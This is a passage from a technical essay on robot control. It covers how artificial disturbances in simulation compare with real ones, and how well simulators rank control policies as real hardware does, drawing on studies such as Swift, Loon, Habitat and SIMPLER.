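- For B, D is 2s², because two independent disturbances now enter at each step. The present error contains w(t−1) and the new d contains −w(t−1), so C is −s². V is (2 − 0.6)s²/0.91, or 1.54s², and the standard deviation is 1.24s.

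A wins. The old disturbance tells B nothing about the next one, so B's corrections only add noise.

Now the disturbances persist from step to step. Their standard deviation is still s, but the correlation is 0.9 between consecutive steps, 0.81 between steps two apart, and so on.

- For A, D is still s². The present error is w(t−1) + 0.3w(t−2) + 0.09w(t−3) and so on, and each of these terms now resembles w(t). C is therefore (0.9 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.729 + …)s², which sums to 0.9s²/0.73, or 1.23s². V is 1.91s², and the standard deviation is 1.38s.
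- For B, D is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)s², or only 0.2s², because the old disturbance nearly cancels the new one. The covariance between one value of d and the next is −0.01s², and it shrinks by a tenth with each further step apart. The same kind of sum gives a C of −0.01s²/0.73, or −0.014s². V is 0.21s², and the standard deviation is 0.46s.

| | Independent disturbances | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
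| Standard deviation of x under A | 1.05s | 1.38s |
| Standard deviation of x under B | 1.24s | 0.46s |

A benchmark could match the size of the real disturbance exactly, draw a new value at each step, and still give the better score to the controller with three times the error. The ranking can be wrong at correlations well below 0.9, since setting the two variances equal shows that B overtakes A at about 0.24.

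Even the best controller for independent disturbances loses to B when the disturbances persist, so how little A corrects does not fully explain its defeat. When the next disturbance is unpredictable, the best correction is u(t) = −0.3x(t), which removes what is left of the old error and leaves x(t+1) = w(t). The standard deviation is then s whether the disturbances are independent or persistent. That beats A and B under independent disturbances, but B does more than twice as well under persistent ones.

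In *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic version of the problem in a simulated electricity network with 20 nodes in a ring. They compared three controllers designed to minimize a combined penalty for errors and control effort. The first relies on its assumptions about the noise being correct, the second guards against errors in those assumptions but treats the noise as independent over time, and the third also guards against correlation. The third had the lowest penalty once the correlation intensity passed 0.15, on a scale that ran up to 10, and only a slightly higher penalty below that. The test is less clean than the example above because raising the correlation also raises the total variance of the noise. The variance is only about 15% higher at an intensity of 0.15, but at 10 it is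 eleven times its starting value, so the greater variance may account for much of the difference there.

Nylöf and colleagues name power networks, navigation systems and air traffic management as real cases of correlated disturbance, and say it is unclear whether robustness to independent noise protects well enough against it. This partly supports the sceptic, but "proves nothing" is too strong. The example shows that a ranking can reverse, but not how often real rankings do. If a walking policy falls over at the slightest simulated push, most engineers would think it less likely to work on hardware, and they would probably be right. The sceptic has a stronger case when two policies have close scores, or when they handle disturbances in different ways, as A and B do.

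### Testing against the worst case

A defender can reply that the example depends on knowing how the disturbances are distributed, and that worst-case testing was designed to work without that knowledge. A policy that survives an adversary's search should survive any other disturbance within the same limits, whether correlated, heavy-tailed or Gaussian.

This reply is good but limited, and it can be tested on the same two controllers. Suppose the adversary can choose any w between −1 and 1 at each step. The worst it can do against A is push steadily in one direction, which makes the error settle where x = 0.3x + 1, at about 1.43. A steady push achieves nothing against B, because B cancels it. The adversary does better by pushing at −1 for a long time and then switching to +1. Because B is still pushing at +1 to cancel the old disturbance, the two pushes add up and the error jumps to 2, so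 A does better on the worst-case test.

Now suppose that w can change by at most 0.2 from one step to the next. A steady push is still allowed, so A's worst error remains 1.43. B's falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which is one-fifth of A's. The test no longer depends on a probability distribution, but the result depends on whether the uncertainty set includes sudden reversals, so someone still has to know how the real disturbance can behave.

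Liang and colleagues raise the same objection with an adversary that blows the wind hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. They argue that guarding against such a wind may make a policy too conservative. In most of their experiments, they limit the change between steps to a fifth of the largest disturbance allowed, the same ratio as in the example.

Their results also show a practical weakness in worst-case testing. An adversary that must change its attack gradually has fewer options than a free one, so with perfect search it could never do more damage. Yet WocaR, a leading method for training policies against the worst case, held up better when Liang and colleagues relaxed the limit on a gradual attack. They suggest that having fewer options makes effective attacks easier to find. If so, the free adversary missed stronger attacks it was allowed to make, and WocaR's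 score against it was too high.

Researchers have a mathematical reason for letting the adversary vary its choices so freely. Many methods for finding a robust policy assume rectangularity, meaning that the adversary's choice in one situation doesn't limit its choice in another. Real friction and mass don't satisfy this assumption, but *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, explains that the problem's tractability depends heavily on it.

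In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the physics can change only gradually. They used five simulated robots and trained each method ten times. In one test, they kept the physics fixed during each run, tried a thousand combinations of settings and recorded the lowest score. In another, an adversary changed the physics during the run by at most a thousandth of the normalized range per step. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches ordinary training under nominal conditions and 1 matches M2TD3, an established method for worst-case training.

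| Training method | Lowest score with fixed physics | Score with gradually changing physics |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL, another adversarial method | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| M2TD3 trained against a gradual adversary | 1.02 | 2.90 |

M2TD3 beats domain randomization in the first test and loses to it in the second. Scores varied too much between training runs for the averages alone to be convincing, but the reversal is clear on the four-legged robot. Domain randomization scored 0.06 to M2TD3's 1.00 with fixed physics and 1.58 to 1.00 with gradual changes, and both gaps are much larger than the usual variation between runs. The method in the last row of the table has an advantage in the second test because its training and test adversaries follow the same rule. But it did no worse than M2TD3 in the first test, which suggests that much of M2TD3's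 conservatism guarded against changes that never occurred.

Widening the set of disturbances to be safe can make the policy too cautious. If the set for a delivery drone includes hurricanes, the policy with the best worst case may be to stay on the ground. But if the set is narrowed to gusts of up to three standard deviations, the guarantee does not cover the larger gusts that Wächter and colleagues found to be common.

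Sánchez Roncero and colleagues measured how much caution reduced performance on a real 38-gram drone, although the caution came from a command limit and not from worst-case training. The drone's standard limit keeps some thrust in reserve, which makes changes in the battery easier to tolerate. A policy trained with a higher limit averaged 99.8 seconds in a 20-lap race, compared with 106.2 for the standard-limit policy, and none of the drones crashed. It also followed a circle at 3.84 m/s with an average error of 8.5 cm, compared with 14.3 cm for the standard-limit policy. In a harder test at 4.08 m/s, though, the higher-limit policy did worse than the standard-limit one. A third policy, which had the higher limit and also received a reading of the battery's voltage, finished the race in 95.2 seconds and followed the circle more accurately than either of the others at both speeds.

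## The case for disturbances fitted to the target system

A drone delivery company can prepare for large gusts without planning for hurricanes. It can measure the wind along its routes, log its batteries' voltage in flight and program the results into its simulator. On this middle view, an artificial disturbance can stand in for a real one, but only if its form and severity come from measurements of the system that the company will deploy. Form matters as much as severity, as the example of controllers A and B showed.

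### The precedent of aircraft gusts

Aircraft engineers have based artificial disturbances on measurements for decades. The Dryden and von Kármán models describe turbulence by its spectrum, which shows how much of the wind's variance comes from long, slow gusts and how much from short, quick ones. For gusts along the direction of flight, the Dryden spectrum is

Φ(Ω) = (2σ²L / π) / (1 + L²Ω²)

Here Ω is the spatial frequency, σ is the standard deviation of the gust speed, and L is a length that sets how far a typical gust extends. Engineers choose σ and L to match measured turbulence for a given altitude and weather. The von Kármán model also uses σ and L but follows real turbulence more closely at high frequencies.

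Those two numbers determine both the size and the persistence of the disturbance. Under the Dryden formula, the correlation between the wind at two points a distance x apart is e^(−x/L). Suppose L is 50 m and a drone flies at 10 m/s, making 50 decisions a second. It moves 20 cm between decisions, so the correlation from one step to the next is e^(−0.004), or 0.996, well above the value of about 0.24 at which B overtook A in the earlier example.

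Regulators rely on such models. The US airworthiness standard for large passenger aircraft, section 25.341 of the federal aviation regulations, requires manufacturers to calculate the loads from continuous turbulence with a von Kármán spectrum and from single hump-shaped gusts. These gusts reach their peak over 30 to 350 feet (9 to 107 m), and manufacturers have to look for the most damaging length because it differs between aircraft.

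This precedent supports the middle view, though it doesn't fully apply to robots. The models are fitted to the atmosphere, which all aircraft share, so one set of measurements can serve many designs. But an engineer who measures the play in one robot's gearbox learns little about another company's robot.

A fit also covers only the features that somebody chose to match, and neither model reproduces the extreme gusts that Wächter and colleagues measured.

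### From a log to a disturbance

For a drone, the whole procedure might run as follows.

1. Engineers fly the real drone and record its commands and sensor readings. They also record its true position from outside, for example with motion-capture cameras, because otherwise they can't tell a sensor error from a real movement.
2. They start a simulated drone in the same state and send it the recorded commands in the same order. The policy has no chance to react to what happens.
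3. They compute the replay error, which measures how far the simulated flight departs from the real one.
4. They model the residual, the part of the real drone's behavior that the simulator failed to predict. Whatever recurs each time the drone is in the same state is a mistake in the simulator, and they correct it. Whatever still varies is a disturbance.
5. They run the policy in the corrected simulator and draw new disturbances from the model, with the measured size and persistence.
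6. They check the model against held-out logs, meaning flights that they did not use to build it.

Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error over a log of T steps as

E = (1/T) × Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

where s_sim(t) and s_real(t) are the simulated and real states at step t. They recommend it for cases where cost, safety or missing hardware rules out testing a policy on the real system, and they treat a high value as a strong sign of a large reality gap.

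The replay error depends heavily on the length of the log, because small mistakes accumulate during a replay. If the simulated drone accelerates by 0.1 m/s² too much, its position is wrong by 5 cm after one second and by 5 m after ten. The same flaw therefore gives a replay error for position of 0.0005 m² over the one-second log and 5 m² over the ten-second log, which is 10,000 times as large. Engineers can avoid this by restarting the simulator from the recorded state every second or so. Balancing robots need such restarts even more, because the recorded commands correct the real robot's tilts rather than the simulated robot's. A long replay can therefore topple the simulated robot even if the simulator is nearly right.

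The held-out logs should be whole flights rather than random moments. Two readings taken a hundredth of a second apart are almost identical, so a model could pass a test on random moments just because its training data included the neighboring readings. A good model's 90% range should contain about 90% of the residuals from the held-out flights. If it contains only 60%, the artificial disturbances are too mild.

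### Fifty seconds of flight

The best-known success of this approach is Swift, an autonomous drone described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). Swift raced three human champions through a course of seven gates using only its own camera, motion sensor and computer.

Much of Swift's simulator was based on measurements even before the team fitted any residuals. They estimated aerodynamic forces from flights on the race track. They calculated the battery's voltage from the motors' power draw, so a hard maneuver lowered it in simulation, as it would in a real battery.

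Kaufmann and colleagues then trained a first policy in this simulator and flew it on the real track, with motion-capture cameras supplying its position. Three runs gave about 50 seconds of data. The largest sensing problem was motion blur, which makes the drone's estimate of its own position drift at high speed. To imitate the drift, the team used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits a distribution over whole curves. Each curve drawn from the distribution is an error that changes smoothly over time, unlike noise redrawn at every step.

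The team modeled errors in the dynamics without randomness because it found them largely repeatable. For any simulated moment, the program found the five most similar recorded moments and used their unexplained accelerations to correct the drone's motion. In the terms of step 4, Swift's dynamics model is a correction to the simulator, and only its perception model is a disturbance.

The team trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the improved simulator, on top of the original 100 million. They did not randomize the drone's dynamics. Swift won 15 of its 25 races, including a majority against each champion, and recorded the fastest time by half a second.

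Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. The policy had no information about its opponent, and no model of blur or aerodynamics could have prepared it for one. Alex Vanover, one of the champions, also reported feeling turbulence when flying close behind Swift. Data collected by a drone flying alone would not include that turbulence.

The evidence that fitting beats domain randomization is weaker than the race results, because it comes from simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's method with three others: a policy trained in an idealized simulator, a policy trained with randomized dynamics and observations, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. All four completed the course under ideal conditions, but only Swift's method could finish a lap when the observations or the dynamics were made more realistic. However, the realistic observation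 errors came from the same fitted model that Swift's policy had trained on, which gave it an advantage. The team acknowledged this and gave the other methods access to the same noise model. All three improved, but none completed the track reliably.

The fit might also have depended on the policy that collected the data, since a policy that takes tighter turns will encounter different errors. The team checked this by flying the improved policy, fitting new residuals to those flights and training again. The two policies' lap times in simulation differed by about 0.02 seconds, versus 0.16 seconds between Swift and the human pilots, so one round of fitting was apparently enough for this drone on this track.

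### Forecast errors over the Pacific

Swift's races lasted only three laps each, but Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from high-altitude balloons until 2021, had to control its balloons for months at a time. It could control only their altitude. To keep a balloon near one place, the controller had to find an altitude where the wind blew the right way, using forecasts that were often wrong.

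The main disturbance is therefore the forecast error, and the harm it does depends on how long it persists. A constant error of 3 m/s carries the balloon 50 km off course in under five hours. If the error is typically the same size but its direction along that line is chosen at random every minute, the displacements mostly cancel, and the balloon is only about 7 km off course after a day. A controller that has to stay within 50 km of its target could ignore the second error but not the first.

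Loon's engineers designed their simulated noise accordingly. In *Systems and methods for simulating wind noise models*, a patent granted in 2020, Rhodes and Candido describe noise that varies with latitude, longitude, altitude and time, so that nearby points have similar errors. The noise can also differ by region and season. This gives it a realistic form, but none of the patent's claims requires its size to match measured forecast errors. Loon's noise was therefore closer to a fitted disturbance than ordinary Gaussian noise is, but it did not clearly meet the middle view's standard for severity.

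Bellemare and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* in 2020, and *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) gives Loon's own account of the project. The controller learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In July 2019 it steered one balloon above Peru while Loon's conventional controller, StationSeeker, steered another nearby, and the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target. A later version flew several balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. It kept them within 50 km of the target more often than StationSeeker did and used less power.

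Loon chose a part of the Pacific where StationSeeker was known to do very well, which makes the win more impressive. But the region also had unusually steady winds. Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere* reports that Scott Osprey of the University of Oxford thought these winds probably contributed to the result and that the system might struggle elsewhere.

Loon's former collaborators later released a public version of the problem. In *The Balloon Learning Environment*, Greaves and Castro (2022) describe a simulator that generates winds with a model trained on historical data, then adds noise to make them more realistic. Researchers who don't have access to a balloon can therefore train controllers in winds that resemble real ones.

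A more recent project, *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schuler, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025), takes the disturbance more directly from measurements. The policy receives winds from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, but the simulated balloon moves with winds built from radiosondes, the instruments that weather services send up twice a day. The difference between the two is the forecast error. Schuler and colleagues considered adding simple noise to the forecast instead, but rejected the idea because real winds can blow in the opposite direction to the forecast, and the wind at one altitude often changes independently of the wind at another.

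The balloon's vertical movement in the simulator also comes from flight tests. The balloon climbs at 1.80 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.14, and descends at 2.80 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.30.

The wind errors may still be too small. Weather services use radiosonde readings to produce their forecasts, so the two sets of winds are not independent. ERA5 also describes weather that has already happened, whereas a balloon in flight would depend on a prediction, which is usually less accurate. Schuler and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation. One of the best, trained on forecasts with a reasonable variety of winds, kept its balloon within 50 km of the target 75% of the time.

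### Fitting a range of physics

Other researchers use real data to set the ranges for domain randomization. An engineer might guess that friction is between 0.2 and 1.0 and run many simulations with values from that range. If the simulated movements resemble the real robot's recorded movements only when friction is between 0.5 and 0.7, the engineer narrows the range to those values. Aljalbout and colleagues describe two versions of this method in their survey. Tiboni and colleagues estimate the best ranges from a fixed set of real recordings, while Chebotar and colleagues keep updating the simulator's settings during training. Aljalbout and colleagues identify repeated fitting, with new data from each round of real tests, as a recent trend.

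By contrast, Akkaya and colleagues automatically widened the ranges of simulator parameters whenever the policy succeeded. Their ranges depend on what the policy can handle, so they may be much wider or much narrower than the variation the real robot will face.

Fitting a range to logged movements can reproduce those movements with the wrong physical values. Suppose a robot pushes itself forward with a force of 100 N and has a mass of 10 kg, so it accelerates at 10 m/s². A simulated robot with twice the force and twice the mass accelerates at the same rate, so an engineer can't detect the mistake from logs of ordinary driving. With a 5 kg load on each, however, the real robot accelerates at 6.7 m/s² and the simulated one at 8 m/s². The engineer could have found the mistake by logging the robot with a load or by weighing it.

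The same problem arises when the simulator lacks a relevant effect altogether. If a stiff cable slows the real arm, the fitting program may raise the joint friction to compensate. The simulated arm will then match the logs, but it will no longer match the real arm once somebody moves the cable. Aljalbout and colleagues list this ability to compensate for unmodelled effects as an advantage of Tiboni and colleagues' method, but it is an advantage only while conditions stay as they were when the logs were recorded.

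### Marking the real robot on the scale

A benchmark can keep its standard disturbances and still use measurements from a real machine, by showing where that machine falls on each severity scale. Chen and colleagues did this for π0.5, a general-purpose model that controls robots from camera images and learned from recorded demonstrations rather than from reward. They trained it further on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse, then tested it in simulation under eight kinds of disturbance, most at four levels of severity.

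In hardware logs, the real robot's delay was 83 ms and the noise in its commands was 0.020 radians. Both values match the second level of the scale, so the first level is milder than the real robot and the third and fourth are harsher. At 60 commands a second, the delay is about five commands long. A joint error of 0.020 radians moves a gripper half a metre away by 1 cm, a large error for inserting a battery.

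Such a marker can change which policy a buyer should prefer. Suppose two policies keep the following shares of their normal performance as the delay grows:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 (the real robot) | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 98% | 95% | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| Policy B | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 81% |

B has the better average, but A does better at the robot's actual delay. If that delay rarely changes, the buyer should choose A. If a busy network sometimes doubles it, B may be safer, and a single marker isn't enough to decide between them.

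The published measurements don't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues give figures for only two of the eight disturbances. They don't explain how they made the logs, how long the robot ran, or whether 83 ms is a typical delay or an unusually long one. They give no measurement for image blur, which at its worst cut the model's performance to a third, while the strongest change in gravity reduced it by only 5%. These percentages measure how closely the simulated arms followed a recorded demonstration, not how often the arms inserted the battery.

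Setting the scale of disturbances from the machine's own logs is still better than borrowing a range from another project. For a combined test of the one-legged hopper, Chen and colleagues adapted disturbances from OmniH2O, a system for controlling a real humanoid. Those ranges have been useful on real hardware, but nobody measured them on a hopper.

### What the fit costs

Rare events are likely to appear only in very long logs. If an event happens at a steady rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This drops to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n hours without the event, its rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. If Boston Dynamics' test fleet walked 2,000 hours in a week without a certain kind of fall, that fall could still happen as often as every 670 hours or so. At that rate, 100 customer robots, each walking 2,000 hours a year, would have about 300 such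 falls a year in total. By the same calculation, an event missing from Swift's 50 seconds of data could still happen as often as every 17 seconds.

Fitted models behave differently outside their data depending on the method, and some don't indicate when they are extrapolating. A standard Gaussian process becomes more uncertain far from its recordings, so the simulated errors there vary more. The nearest-neighbour method always applies corrections from five neighbours, however distant, so a drone that flew much faster than in its recordings would receive corrections from slower flight.

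Disturbances fitted to one place and time may also not match another. Schuler and colleagues found that policies trained on winds over one region, such as the southwestern United States, did much worse over another, such as the equator, than policies trained on the second region's winds. Swift's perception depends on the track looking as it did in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make it fail. Gearboxes wear and batteries age, so even a robot that stays in one place eventually needs new measurements. Repeating Swift's measurement flights would take a minute but require a hall with motion-capture cameras.

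Engineers can widen a fitted disturbance, for example by testing at one, one and a half and two times the measured noise. This guards against larger versions of the disturbances in the logs, but not against kinds the logs lack, such as an opponent when the logs were recorded on an empty race track.

The greatest loss from fitting disturbances to one system is generality, the main attraction of simulated disturbances as a proxy. If one laboratory fits its tests to a walking robot and another to a drone, comparing their scores won't show which training method is better. The laboratories could share the fitting procedure, or pool measurements from many machines, as aircraft engineers did with measurements of the atmosphere. But a range of disturbances based on pooled measurements describes a population of machines, so a buyer with one unusual robot is again relying on a general test.

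For that buyer, a fitted test is better than one built on round numbers because it resolves the sceptic's complaints about size and persistence wherever the logs are good, but it doesn't meet the demand for a comparison with hardware. Replay error measures how closely a simulator's motion matches the real machine's, and a simulator can match nearly every moment of a flight yet miss the one slip that decides whether a policy fails. Swift and Loon's balloons show that fitted or partly fitted disturbances can help train a policy that works, but choosing between two finished policies requires evidence that the one that does better in the simulator also does better on the real machine.

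## Whether simulators rank policies as real hardware does

The simplest way to check a simulator is to run several trained policies in it without artificial disturbances, run the same policies on the real robot, and compare the scores. If the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order under nominal conditions, such as on a dry floor, there is little reason to trust its ranking when the floor is greasy.

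### Measuring agreement

Let R be a policy's real score and S its simulated score. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[ Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² ]

R̄ and S̄ are the averages over the policies. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and a value near 0 means there is little or no linear relation. The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so only the policies' order matters.

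Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, because some ranking mistakes matter more than others. The violation for two policies is the difference between their real scores if the simulator misorders them, and zero otherwise. The measure is the average of each policy's largest violation, so lower is better.

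Suppose four policies have the following success rates on a real robot and in two simulators:

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Policy B | 75% | 65% | 30% |
| Policy C | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Policy D | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbouring policies in the ranking, so ρ is 0.8 for both. Simulator 1 swaps A and B, which are only 5 points apart in reality. Its mean maximum rank violation is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.025, and its r is 0.99. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which are 35 points apart, so its violation is 0.175 and its r is 0.62. Simulator 1's mistake hardly matters, because with 20 real trials per policy, a 5-point gap is a difference of one successful trial.

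All three measures ignore absolute accuracy. A simulator that exactly halved every policy's success rate would get a perfect result on each of them.

### Nine agents in a scanned room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked in *Sim2Real Predictivity* whether results from the Habitat Challenge 2019, a simulated competition, would hold on a real robot. In the competition, an agent receives the distance and direction of a goal and must find its way there through an unfamiliar building. The agents in the study could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop, and succeeded if they stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

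All nine agents trained with reinforcement learning in the Habitat simulator for 500 million steps each, in scans of 72 buildings. Each agent had a different combination of vision (a color camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from color images) and simulator version. The three versions differed in how much noise affected the robot's movements and in whether the robot could slide along walls.

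Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat. A small wheeled robot called LoCoBot then drove five routes in each layout, three times for each agent. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the matching runs in Habitat took less than a minute.

Under the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was higher, at 0.60, for a score that also penalizes detours, but the simulator still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

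Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit an obstacle, it slid along it and kept going, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Some agents had learned to cut corners by pressing into walls. The software measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall, so an agent's route could appear shorter than the shortest possible one.

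Six of the nine agents had trained with sliding switched off, yet most of these also succeeded almost every time when tested with it on. The flaw therefore seems to have helped even agents that had never learned to exploit it, probably because a robot that slides off obstacles seldom gets stuck. This made the test so easy that it no longer separated good agents from bad ones.

Kadian and colleagues then tested eleven levels of movement noise, each with sliding on and off, to find the setting whose scores best matched the real ones. The best setting had no sliding and no noise. It raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the detour score, and it left 5 misordered pairs. The remaining mistakes were also smaller. Based on the published averages, the largest real gap between two misordered agents fell from 0.20 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

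The improved figures probably make the simulator look somewhat better than it is, because Kadian and colleagues chose the setting using the same nine agents and room on which they evaluated it. The figures show that the simulator could be tuned to fit these results. A fairer test would rank new agents, or the same agents in another room, without further tuning.

The simulator ranked the agents most accurately without noise, which is also a problem for the middle view, because the noise model was fitted to motion-capture measurements of the LoCoBot. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the model may not have matched the conditions in their room. If so, measuring the disturbance once, in another laboratory, was not enough to model it in theirs.

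### Robot arms

Most later studies use robot arms and policies trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Li and colleagues established this approach with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes. They approximated real scenes by pasting a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, copying real textures onto the objects, and tuning the simulated arm to match the real arm's motion more closely when replaying the same commands.

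"Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation" compared six policies in a simulator and on one of Google's robots. The tasks were picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.924, and the rank violation, which is 0 when the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real robot, averaged 0.056. Scoring each policy by how accurately it predicts the actions in recorded demonstrations takes less effort, but its correlation with real success was only 0.31. The whole study, which also included a smaller robot, covered about 1,500 evaluation episodes.

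Li and colleagues also randomized the scene's appearance and averaged the results over the variants. The correlation fell to 0.78 on average, and from 0.94 to 0.49 on the drawer tasks. A scene matched to the real one was clearly better for ranking these policies than a broad random set, as the middle view would predict.

Most recent general-purpose policies rely on a camera mounted on the robot's moving wrist, and a flat photograph can't reproduce that camera's view. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues solved this by reconstructing the whole scene in three dimensions from a few minutes of video. They tested five policies in six scenes, with 20 real trials of each policy in each scene, or 600 in total. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.83 across the scenes. They also compared their simulated scores with those from RoboArena, a real-robot evaluation shared between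 laboratories, and found a correlation of 0.98, but across only four policies because RoboArena had no results for the fifth.

Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, built a much larger collection of simulated homes and other buildings, and also used RoboArena for comparison. For picking up objects, they found that simulated results correlated with results from 752 real picking tasks, with an r of 0.96 and a ρ of 0.98. They don't state in the text how many policies this covers, but unless some tied, there must have been at least eight, because with seven, a single swap of neighbours in the ranking would lower ρ to 0.96. The simulated and real scenes were different, so the result suggests that the simulator captures a policy's general skill at picking. Opening and closing tasks had fewer real trials and less certain correlations.

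X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket. Adding three tasks that need precision lowers it to 0.74. Both figures compare tasks for a single policy, so they show that tasks which were hard for this policy on the robot also tended to be hard for it in the simulator. This isn't evidence that the simulator can be used to determine which of two policies is better.

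In *DREAM*, a smaller study, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) reconstructed one workspace and compared three policies on two tasks, with 15 real trials per policy and task. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks.

| Study | Policies | Tasks or scenes | Real trials | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 | one room, three layouts | 405 | 0.18, then 0.84 after tuning |
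| Li and colleagues, Google robot | 6 | 3 | part of about 1,500 episodes | 0.92 |
| Jain and colleagues, own scenes | 5 | 6 | 600 | 0.83 |
| Jain and colleagues, against RoboArena | 4 | RoboArena's average | RoboArena's own | 0.98 |
| Kim and colleagues, picking | probably 8 or more | 1 | 752 | 0.96 |
| X Square Robot | 1 | 8 | not stated | 0.74 |
| Sato and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 90 | 0.98 and 0.99 |

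### How a poor judge can get a high correlation

A simulator can achieve most of these figures without ranking good policies correctly. Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 75% and 80% of the time on the robot, and 80%, 75% and 70% of the time in the simulator. The simulator reverses their order, and r is −1. Adding a fourth policy that always fails in both raises r to 0.98, although the simulator still misorders every pair of the three good policies. The mean maximum rank violation is only about 0.06, close to the average that Li and colleagues reported. The Spearman correlation does reveal the problem, since it is only 0.2.

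Studies often include weak policies because a simulator is useless if bad policies score well in it. Li and colleagues included a policy from the very beginning of training, and Jain and colleagues included an early version of one of their stronger policies. Sato and colleagues say they added a third type of policy to cover a wider range of performance. The resulting correlations are good evidence that these simulators can identify a policy that isn't ready, but weaker evidence that they can rank the top two candidates correctly.

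Pooling several tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose policy A succeeds on 90% of easy trials and 20% of hard ones, and policy B on 80% and 10%. A simulator that swaps the two policies' scores on each task ranks them in the wrong order both times. Yet r across the four pairs of scores is 0.96, because the simulator's scores are still much higher on the easy task than on the hard one. *H2RBench* (2026) pools four training methods and four tasks in this way and reaches an r of 0.971, and *WorldComposer* (2026) pools four policies, three tasks and several levels of difficulty and reaches 0.91. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the correlation separately for each scene. Their 0.83 is more convincing than several of the higher numbers for that reason, and because the lowest of their six values was 0.81.

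When a study compares only a few policies, the simulator and hardware rankings can also agree by chance. A random ordering of three policies would be right one time in six. With four policies, the usual approximate 95% interval around a correlation of 0.98 runs from about 0.3 to almost 1.

Jain and colleagues' result also depended on extra training. Without it, the policies did too poorly in the reconstructed scenes for the simulator to rank them reliably. The team therefore briefly trained a copy of each policy on a mixture that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. They ran these copies in the simulator but used the original policies in the real trials. Longer training on the mixture weakened the correlation between simulated and real results.

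Older benchmarks can fail completely to rank the same policies. Jain and colleagues trained theirs for LIBERO, a popular set of simulated arm tasks in hand-built scenes, and nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, but on the real robot they ranged from poor to very good. As with the sliding robots in Habitat, the simulated scores were too uniformly high to show much about which policy was best.

In X Square Robot's results, the simulated ranking may reverse the real one. The company chose the policy for its hardware comparison because it performed best on ManipArena, a real-robot benchmark. In the company's simulated comparison of four policies, the same model came last, with 4% success against 26% for π0.5, which Chen and colleagues also tested. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and the policies were trained on simulated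 demonstrations for the simulated comparison. But a hardware comparison of all four policies is needed before treating the simulated ranking as the real one.

### Simulators learned from video

The evidence for learned simulators is mixed. The strong correlation that Wang and colleagues reported held on each of four tasks, for four types of policy, including versions saved partway through training. However, they trained their simulator on about 600 recorded episodes for each task, and chose the 20 starting arrangements for each test from the range those episodes covered.

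Jain and colleagues tested a more general video model, Ctrl-World, in their own varied scenes. It often generated false events when the robot touched an object, which made the runs hard to score, and its mean maximum rank violation was 0.23. A learned simulator may therefore rank policies poorly in unfamiliar scenes, even if it ranks them well on a task it was thoroughly trained on.

### The right order with the wrong success rate

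Sato and colleagues' simulator ranked their policies perfectly but mostly underestimated their success rates by 7 to 14 percentage points. Errors of that size hardly matter for choosing a policy, but they matter a great deal for a safety claim. If a robot succeeds 93% of the time, underestimating its success rate by 7 points doubles its apparent failure rate, from 7% to 14%.

Simulated scores err in both directions, so a user cannot correct them by adding a few points to each. Wang and colleagues' simulator tended to overstate performance on three of its four tasks. X Square Robot's policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones.

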